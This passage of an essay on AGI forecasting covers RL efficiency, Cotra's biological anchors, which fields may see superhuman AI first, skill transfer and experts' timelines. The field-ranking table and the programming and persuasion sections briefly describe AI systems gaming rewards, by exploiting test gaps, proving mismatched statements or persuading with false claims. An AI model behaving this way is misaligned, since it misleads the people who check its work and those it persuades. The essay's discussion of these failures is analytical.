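The last column assumes that developers can double Ord's slope. Combining the optimistic column with the optimistic row would double count any discoveries that account for both. Even so, reasonable assumptions give anything from a few years to more than a decade. These times are for RL alone, and pretraining and inference would also contribute.

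Computing power may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, they may have so much of the total that their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production. That would lengthen any delay from inefficient RL.

If Ord is right, AGI by a given date becomes less likely in both case A and case B, even if a forecaster's weights on the cases stay the same. In the earlier example, the chance of AGI by 2030 was 0.60 in case A and 0.35 in case B. If RL's inefficiency lowers each by 0.15, the overall forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.29, a bigger change than moving half the weight on case A to case C. A forecaster who expects RL to keep getting more efficient has little reason to make this adjustment.

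Takeoff could also start more slowly if the first AGI needs a lot of compute to run. If each copy needed 30 times more inference compute than Davidson assumed, the chips that run 100 million copies in his example would run only about 3 million. At the rate Epoch estimates, falling costs would make up the difference in one and a half to two years.

More efficient RL might not be enough to give models skills across many fields. If skills learned in mathematics and coding don't carry over, progress towards AGI would be limited by how fast developers could build tasks for other fields.

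## How much computation would learning from scratch take?

RL on a language model builds on what the model has learned from people. A system that learned from scratch would presumably need more computation, but nobody has trained a general AI this way. The best-known estimates therefore come from biology, the only known source of general intelligence.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a report that estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra told the podcaster Daniel Filan that she takes this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's. She also said that a model somewhat less capable than a human might be enough to cause such a change.

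Earlier forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would be cheap. Cotra thought they had underestimated the computation needed to find the right program to run on it. She estimated that computation in six ways, which she calls anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right comparison. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report and are based on the algorithms of 2020.

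| Anchor | What it compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as short, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
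| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

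The neural network anchors have most of the weight. They extrapolate from how much data existing networks needed, so they depend on how developers already train AI. The lifetime and evolution anchors add up computation that occurred in nature, so they are the better guide to learning without a stock of human text.

### One brain growing up

To work out the lifetime anchor, Cotra needed to know how much computation a brain does. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate counts about one operation per signal. That gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the peak speed of a single modern AI chip. She counts a person as growing up until the age of 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

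10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. In the interview with Filan, she compares cameras with eyes, which are smaller and sharper and take fewer resources to make. Engineers have had about a century to improve cameras, compared with the hundreds of millions of years evolution had to improve eyes. She expects learning algorithms to lag behind brains in the same way, though the gap depends on the measure. Solar panels, for example, convert more of the sunlight they receive than leaves do, but take far more resources to produce.

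The other reason is that AI developers had already used nearly as much computation as the lower totals. If 10²⁴ FLOP were typically enough, projects on the scale of AlphaStar would have had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. None had done so, and companies would have been spending much more if success had been that close. According to Epoch AI, the last correction raised the anchor from about 10²⁷ FLOP to about 10²⁸.

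Later models support raising the figure. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice Cotra's estimate for a human upbringing. The largest published estimate for a training run, from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times Cotra's estimate. No model released in 2025 could do everything a 32-year-old can. So either current methods learn much less efficiently than a brain, or the brain does far more computation than Cotra assumed. The unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP could still be right for an algorithm that nobody has found.

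### Every nervous system since the first

Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor treats natural selection as one training run. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) reproduces her calculation. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She also needs the total computation of all animals alive at a typical moment.

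Most animals are tiny. There are about 10²¹ nematodes (small worms) alive today, and Cotra assumes that each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they perform about 10²⁵, slightly more than the 7 × 10²⁴ of 7 billion human brains. For nearly all of evolutionary history there were no humans, so Cotra lets nematodes stand for the average ancestor:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

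The report's figure for this anchor is 10⁴¹, which is ten trillion times the lifetime median. Some later articles quote it as 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁵.

### How soon could developers afford it?

Training computation for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. From the 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of years needed to reach a total T is

years = log(T ÷ (5 × 10²⁶)) ÷ log(yearly growth).

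Reaching 10²⁸ operations takes a further 20-fold increase in computation, and reaching 10⁴¹ takes a 200-trillion-fold increase. The table also shows what happens if computation grows only 2.5-fold a year, and if better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year.

| Yearly growth | Years to 10²⁸ | Years to 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Computation 5× | 1.9 | 20 |
| Computation 2.5× | 3.3 | 36 |
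| Computation 5×, algorithms 3× | 1.1 | 12 |
| Computation 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 1.5 | 16 |

The figures in the lifetime column are plausible, because they require only a few more years of growth in compute and past projections have been too low. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the published estimate of what it actually used.

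The evolution column is not credible, because no economy could pay for that much computation. Suppose the 2025 run cost $500 million. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would eventually fall by a factor of a million and then level off. Even at that price, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about $100 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of the world's current economic output. She also assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, which is about $300 billion today. That would buy around 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, so better algorithms would have to reduce the requirement by a factor of about 300,000. Cotra assumed they would reduce it by a factor of at most 100,000 by 2100. Economic growth would narrow the gap, but only over many decades.

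The tripling from algorithms matches the pretraining estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but their 90% interval runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 per year. They measured how well models predict text, and algorithms that improve text prediction may not help a system that learns by acting.

The lifetime anchor provides a rough check on this. Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the 2025 run was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is ten times the lifetime median, yet it did not produce transformative AI. So the median is too low for today's methods, or much of the improvement in language models doesn't apply to brain-like learning. Cotra assumed that the requirement for this anchor would halve only every three and a half years. At that rate, the 2025 run was about a seventh of the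 requirement.

### Which anchor fits which belief?

The lifetime anchor suits someone who expects researchers to find an algorithm that learns as a brain does. It counts only the learning that happens after birth, but a newborn's genes already specify the layout of its brain, its drives and its rules for learning, all of which took a long time to evolve. Researchers would have to design these things themselves. If they can, a lack of computation is unlikely to delay them for long. Some, like the neuroscience-focused AI researcher Steven Byrnes, expect brain-like AI to need much less computation than current training runs.

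The evolution anchor suits someone who thinks researchers can't design such an algorithm and would have to search for it by trial and error. Few people think the search would have to be as blind as natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the report, *Biological Anchors*. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 review of it, Yudkowsky thinks the right comparison for training is somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, and that new paradigms will tend to move AI towards the childhood end.

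Human data lets a language model skip part of this work. Evolved brains produced the text, so a model that learns to predict it learns some of their abilities without repeating the evolutionary search that produced those brains. It also gains knowledge that people have accumulated through culture. The evolution anchor doesn't include this help from culture, but the lifetime anchor implicitly does, because a person could not become a scientist by age 32 without learning language from parents and mathematics from teachers.

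A system that learned only from its own experience would therefore have to rediscover human culture, even if it had a brain-like algorithm. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had a full 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity, the total would be 10³⁵ FLOP. This figure isn't in Cotra's report, and it is crude because it counts all brain activity as research and assumes a full lifetime of it even for the many people who died as children. But it suggests that learning without any human text could take far more computation than the lifetime anchor implies. Silver and Sutton don't propose to give up human text, so their programme would avoid much of this computation.

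These beliefs lead to very different forecasts. If AGI needs a brain-like algorithm, it could arrive soon after someone finds one, so its date depends almost entirely on how long the search takes. If developers have to repeat something like evolution, AGI is out of reach for most of this century. A forecaster who puts a lot of weight on case C should decide how to divide that weight between the two beliefs, since the division could affect the forecast more than the total does.

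Cotra combined the anchors by averaging them, as in the earlier formula for combining cases. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, by David Roodman, objects that the anchors are all measurements of one quantity, and that uncertain measurements should be combined by multiplying their probability distributions. Multiplying favours values that are possible under every anchor, so it would reduce the probability of both extremes. It would be right for readings from several thermometers in the same room, but the anchors are closer to rival theories, which averaging suits better. Someone who thinks a brain-like algorithm exists, for example, has no reason to consult the evolution anchor.

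### Would the environment have to be simulated too?

Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains. Sempere points out that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a neural network.

The extra computation could be tiny or enormous. Sempere estimates that running the game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Running one copy for all of evolutionary history would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹, but one copy couldn't hold 10²¹ animals. At the other extreme, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

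Cotra replies that simulating the environment probably wouldn't take most of the computation. Supplying text takes almost none, and game-playing programs use about as much computation as the games they play. A rough calculation supports her for large animals. If developers used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second for the environment, less than half of what they used for the neurons, every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface would get almost 10¹² FLOP per second, about as much as a good graphics card. But if they divided the same amount among 10²¹ worms, each worm's surroundings would get only 4,000 FLOP per second. So the answer depends on whether the worms matter, and nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence.

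Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours on this question and made little progress, so they tried to set an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy available instead. The researcher Ege Erdil had calculated that all the energy the Earth received from the Sun could power 10⁴⁵ FLOP at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of a human brain and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the efficiency of the whole human body. Both results are close to Cotra's figure, which is reassuring about the estimate for neurons. They don't settle how much computation simulating the environment would take, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a storm in detail than the storm itself contains.

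Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Even if evolution fails to produce intelligence on nearly every other planet, intelligent beings can only look back on a history in which it succeeded. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate that this could raise the computation required by up to a factor of a million.

Other considerations lower the figure. Natural selection gets very little information from each animal, roughly whether it survived and how many offspring it left, while neural network training calculates how each weight should change. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, therefore considers the evolution anchor very conservative, and Marius Hobbhahn, who studies AI risk, proposed cutting its weight in the forecast to 3%. It seems more reasonable to treat the anchor as a rough ceiling than as the likely requirement, although the environment and luck make even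 that ceiling uncertain.

### Can brains and computers be compared at all?

A more basic objection is that an operation in a brain and an operation in a chip may have little in common. Alexander's 2022 review makes the comparison with planes, whose fuel consumption nobody could have predicted by studying birds, because planes don't flap their wings. Similarly, AI researchers and nematodes work so differently that the effort one needed may be no guide to the effort the other needed.

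The brain estimate also leaves out any computation inside neurons, and many people suspect that there is a lot of it. Cotra answers that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processes inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as one synapse to dominate the total. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith looked for such hidden computation and found most of the candidates implausible. These arguments support 10¹⁵ as an estimate of what the brain does, but they can't establish that a machine would need the same amount.

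Cotra accepted much of this uncertainty. The high end of her final distribution for the training requirement is about 10²² times the low end. With a range that wide, the anchors can rule out very confident claims, such as that AGI must be centuries away, but they can't narrow the date to a particular decade without good forecasts of spending and algorithms.

### Is computation the bottleneck?

Cotra's method assumes that once a developer can afford enough computation, transformative AI will probably follow. Epoch AI gives some reasons to think so. Researchers proposed many successful deep learning methods decades before computers were fast enough to make them competitive. The computation used in training had also grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while a study of image recognition found that algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012.

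Much of that history comes from fields where data was plentiful. Karnofsky notes that developers must also arrange for the AI to attempt the task they care about a huge number of times, which may be prohibitively difficult. Cotra told Filan much the same, and gave missing data and environments as reasons transformative AI could come later than her model suggests. The problem is worse for experience-driven learning in settings like Ord's café, where practice is slow and expensive. In those settings, both anchors give a minimum amount of computation, and the date depends on how soon someone builds the practice environments.

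Yudkowsky thought a new paradigm would make such estimates obsolete. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers looking for something better would probably find it sooner.

### How the forecast turned out

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). By then, a median in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late to him. Cotra had already brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022. Alexander argues that most of her framework held up but that one number was badly wrong.

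Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, so she assumed halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

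Together with some smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

The anchors hardly affected the result. Alexander says that the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network that plans over hours to days gives nearly the same date. The cancelling depends, however, on the weights Cotra happened to choose. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cancelling isn't reassuring. It says that a method which produces an anchor that mostly counts computation by worms doesn't reflect how humans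 evolved, and that the other anchors deserve suspicion too. This is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor as a best guess, but a weaker criticism of it as an upper bound.

They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm arrived. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 changed the trend, but too little to explain Cotra's error. The reply cites an estimate that GPT-5 used only about two and a half times the training computation of GPT-4, far less than the usual hundredfold increase. If so, much of the improvement came from something Cotra wasn't measuring. Reasoning models still start from pretraining on human text, so they aren't a new paradigm as defined here, but they weakened the link between training computation and ability that her method depends on.

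Neither article tests the lifetime or evolution anchor. The progress since 2020 came from systems that learned from human text and then from experience, and this route took less computation than Cotra expected. A forecaster can't apply the same reduction to estimates for learning from scratch, because nobody has yet measured how fast its algorithms are improving.

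## Which fields would see superhuman AI first?

In case B, AI becomes superhuman at some kinds of work years before others, because it improves fastest where feedback is quick, easy to get and hard to fake. A single date for "superhuman AI" would then be misleading, and forecasters would need a separate date for each field, or at least for each group of similar fields.

### Learning Go without human games

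The clearest example of learning without human data is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. Its predecessor, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, first learned to predict human experts' moves, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it learned by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead, which usually produced a stronger move than the network's first choice. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual winner. A better network made the search stronger, so the next games provided better training data.

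AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught program could beat it.

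In Go, then, learning from experience clearly worked better than imitation. But a system that used both still got far above human level. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, plus human games, and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat Master easily, so the human data may have made Master somewhat weaker.

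The same approach worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It overtook the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) in under two hours. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 chips were generating games in parallel. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on a single chip. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero doesn't show that skill in one game helps with another, only that the method works in several games.

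This worked because board games provide a perfect simulator, an exact score and as much practice as a developer's chips allow. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. But a World Economic Forum article (2017) pointed out that most real problems are messier than Go.

### Ranking the fields

The table ranks five fields by how closely they meet these conditions. The waiting times are rough estimates.

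| Field | Source of reward | Typical wait | How a system could get the reward without doing good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Prove a statement that doesn't match the original problem |
| Programming | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Exploit gaps in the tests |
| Computer security | An attack that works | Minutes to days | Exploit a mistake in the test setup |
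| Laboratory science | Measurements | Hours to years | Get a result that nobody can repeat |
| Management | Profit, staff turnover and similar figures | Months to years | Get lucky, or harm the company's future |

Superhuman AI is likely to appear first in formal mathematics, at proving statements. The results from autumn 2026 suggest that it is close or already here for some kinds of problem. AI may take longer to surpass mathematicians at choosing what to prove, because a proof checker can't test whether a theorem is interesting.

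Programming should follow soon after, at least for tasks with a clear specification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model can pass the tests with code that isn't really correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, no test today can check whether a program will be easy to change in three years, which is part of good engineering. AI should therefore surpass programmers at writing code before it surpasses them at designing large systems.

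In security, attackers have a clear reward, since a break-in either works or fails. Defensive success is harder to measure, because a system that has survived every attack so far may still have a flaw. AI should therefore become superhuman at finding weaknesses before it becomes superhuman at keeping an organisation secure, although defenders can use the same skill to find and fix their own weaknesses.

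In laboratory science, AI can already help with planning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Experts can already write such protocols, so this shows AI catching up with human expertise rather than exceeding it. Superhuman ability should come first in areas with fast, automated experiments or good simulators, and much later where each result takes years.

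Management should come last because profit, though a real consequence, depends heavily on luck. Suppose the better of two strategies raises profits by 2%, while luck typically moves them by 10%. It would then take about 200 companies using each strategy to tell which is better with reasonable confidence. AI managers will probably stay close to the level of good human managers for some time, except at parts of the job that a computer can score, such as scheduling. Forecasters may also have little warning of progress. In its comparison of fields, METR noted that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both.

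### Do the measurements fit the ranking?

AI is improving at security tasks about as fast as the ranking suggests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' 80% time horizon on these tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months, so two fields with good automatic rewards have improved at similar rates.

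The security trend, like METR's, is weak at the top of the scale because only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also tested models on two simulated attacks against small company networks. Mythos Preview completed the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending the networks. The trend also can't show whether models improved through practice at security or mostly through general programming skill.

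METR's July 2025 comparison covers more varied work. Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. For Tesla's self-driving system, which METR had to measure differently, the doubling time was about 20 months.

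Driving fits the prediction, since crashes are rare and too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. Computer use fits less well, because models were much worse at it than at programming, even though a program can usually check whether they completed a task. A good reward isn't enough if a model lacks some basic skill, and OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks.

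A low starting level matters less to a forecast than a slow rate of improvement, because a constant gap only adds a fixed delay. But if one field's horizon doubles every four months and another's every 20, the gap between them grows 28-fold in two years.

METR's comparison is a weak test of the ranking as a whole because it has almost no data on the fields where the theory predicts slow progress. This is because benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through RL.

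### Superhuman persuasion

Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into the ranking, because no program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after chatting with an AI or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

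AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 300 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

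So AI can surpass experts in a field with no exact automatic reward by recalling and writing down facts much faster than people can. A forecaster who expects superhuman performance only in fields with verifiable rewards will miss cases like this. But the result is weaker evidence against the ranking itself, because the AI didn't need better arguments than a world champion's to win. It used facts that people had already written down, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on human text.

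Developers could also train directly for persuasion by paying people to have short conversations and report their opinions. That reward would come fairly quickly, but a model could easily earn it with false claims. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. Training on this reward would therefore do little to make a model truthful.

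### Does skill spread from one field to another?

How long AI stays uneven depends on whether practice in fields with good rewards also improves performance elsewhere. Suppose the horizon in programming doubles every four months, and each doubling brings a fraction s of a doubling in some other field that gets no useful practice of its own. The time the other field needs to reach programming's current level is

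time = 4 months × log₂(gap) ÷ s.

A 50-fold gap closes in about two years if skill transfers fully (s = 1) and in seven and a half years if a quarter of it does (s = 0.25). With full transfer, AI would be uneven across fields for only a short time compared with the timescales of most AGI forecasts.

Early evidence suggested that the training method strongly affects how well gains in one field transfer to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. They then trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Its average score on four tests that require little reasoning rose from 46% to 53% after RL, but fell to 29% or lower after imitation of a stronger model's solutions. But about 60% of the gain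 from RL came from a single conversation test on which the original model had scored only 10%, and the RL-trained model barely improved at following instructions.

Cheng and colleagues, who found that two models trained on the same problems often moved in opposite directions on other tasks, propose an explanation. In their mathematical model, RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and the change carries over to similar tasks. For one training problem,

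new preference ∝ old preference × (preference after training ÷ preference before)^similarity.

Here, the first two preferences are for a strategy on the new task, and the two in brackets are for the same strategy on the training problem. Suppose RL raises the use of algebra on the training problem from 50% to 80%, and trial and error falls from 50% to 20%. On a new task with similarity 1, a model that used algebra 60% of the time and trial and error 40% will now use algebra 86% of the time and trial and error 14%. This shift helps if the new task needs algebra but hurts if it needs trial and error. In line with this, one of their models used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question after RL, down from 3.2.

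*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on mathematics, scored by a program, with RL on open-ended conversation, scored by a network that predicts human preferences. Both used the same small model and the same number of training prompts. The table shows the model's scores in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
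| RL on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice carried over well to programming, but on two conversation tests it produced only 45% and 71% of the improvement that came from direct conversation practice with a learned reward. The conversation practice also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. So fields without a verifiable reward may not have to wait for skills to transfer from other fields. But the learned reward comes from human preferences, so it is better suited to catching up with people than to finding strategies they don't yet appreciate. *RLPR* (2025) has the same limit because it rewards a model for assigning a high probability to a reference answer, which someone must already know.

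Skills learned in one kind of computer work also transfer to others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an action. RL on typed commands alone raised its prediction score for those commands from 33 to 47, and its scores for software engineering, web search and the use of other programs by 5 to 12 points. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that skills transfer better when developers use practice environments with richer information and more complex planning.

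These experiments suggest that skill transfers well between similar kinds of computer work and only partly to other kinds. But most used small models practising in one or two fields, while large developers can train on many. They also used tests that human experts can already pass, so they don't show whether superhuman skill transfers. For now, a forecaster should expect gaps in AI skill between mathematics, programming and security to close quickly, and the gap between these fields and management to last much longer.

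### How much would physical experiments slow things down?

Silver and Sutton argue that advances based on physical experience can come only as fast as events in the real world. A drug designed by AI, for example, would still need trials that take time. They suggest that this limit may act as "a natural brake" on the pace of AI self-improvement. The limit would hardly slow mathematics, programming, or the parts of AI research that consist of writing and running code.

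Laboratories can partly offset the slowness of experiments by running them in parallel. A thousand week-long experiments would take 19 years one at a time, but only ten weeks in ten rounds of 100. Each round can build on the results of earlier ones, an advantage that would be mostly lost if all the experiments ran at once. Running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any single experiment. A trial that has to follow patients for two years will still take two years if more patients are added, though its result will be more reliable.

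Simulation can replace some experiments. Silver and Sutton suggest using a materials simulator to reward a system that designs stronger materials. They also propose world models, which predict the consequences of a system's actions and improve as real results come in. A system could then practise in simulation and use the laboratory mainly to check its best ideas. But a system that trains against an imperfect simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and only physical tests would reveal this. Simulation therefore reduces delays from experiments most in fields such as materials science, where the physics is fairly well understood, and least in medicine, where nobody can yet simulate a whole patient accurately.

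Forecasters can estimate how much AI could speed up a project from the share of its time spent waiting for the physical world. If that share is w, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project becomes at most 1/w times faster. A drug that takes four years to design and two years to test could be ready in two years, three times faster. A software project that spends 1% of its time waiting could become up to 100 times faster. During a takeoff that transforms software within a year, medicine might therefore advance only a few times faster than it does today, until doctors and regulators trust simulations enough to accept shorter trials.

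## If a new method is needed, how long would it take?

In case C, AGI can't arrive until researchers find a new paradigm and get it working at full scale. One way to estimate how long that would take is to ask people who think current language models aren't enough. Another is to look at how often AI research has produced advances of that size.

### What the doubters expect

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. According to Fortune (2026), he said in January 2026 that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence. That objection fits older models better than today's, which also learn from images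 and from RL. But LeCun's standard is higher than good test scores, because he defines intelligence as solving new problems without having been trained to solve them (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*).

Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that in September LeCun still thought language models would not lead to human-like intelligence. In January 2025, he expected a new paradigm to replace them within three to five years.

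Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answers "Probably so." In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029. His tests for AGI included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI has since made much more progress on converting proofs than on cooking.

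In talks he gave before ChatGPT's release, Sutton estimated a 25% chance that by 2030 people would understand intelligence well enough to build minds rivalling their own, and a 50% chance that they would by 2040.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), guessed in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that he thought the field was returning to research because models generalise far worse than people do. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his remarks.

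Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI, by which he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. He thought the missing pieces, such as continual learning, were difficult but solvable, so his estimate isn't purely a forecast for case C. He would probably give an earlier date now. Within about two months, he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where he planned to use Claude to speed up research on pretraining (The Decoder, *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*). More recently, he has said that AI can finish in weeks some work that would have taken leading experts years (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

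In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He later estimated that human-level continual learning was 5 to 10 years away.

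| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A paradigm that replaces language models | 2028–2030 | January 2025 |
| Marcus | AGI, by his own tests | Not by 2029 | 2022 |
| Sutton | Minds that rival ours | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Before ChatGPT |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a human | 2030–2045 | November 2025 |
| Karpathy | AI that can do any economically valuable task | About 2035 | October 2025 |
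| Patel | Human-like learning in any white-collar job | 50% by 2032 | June 2025 |

None of them expects to wait until the end of the century. Their dates overlap with those of people who build language models. At the same Davos meeting where LeCun spoke, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put human-level AGI 5 to 10 years away.

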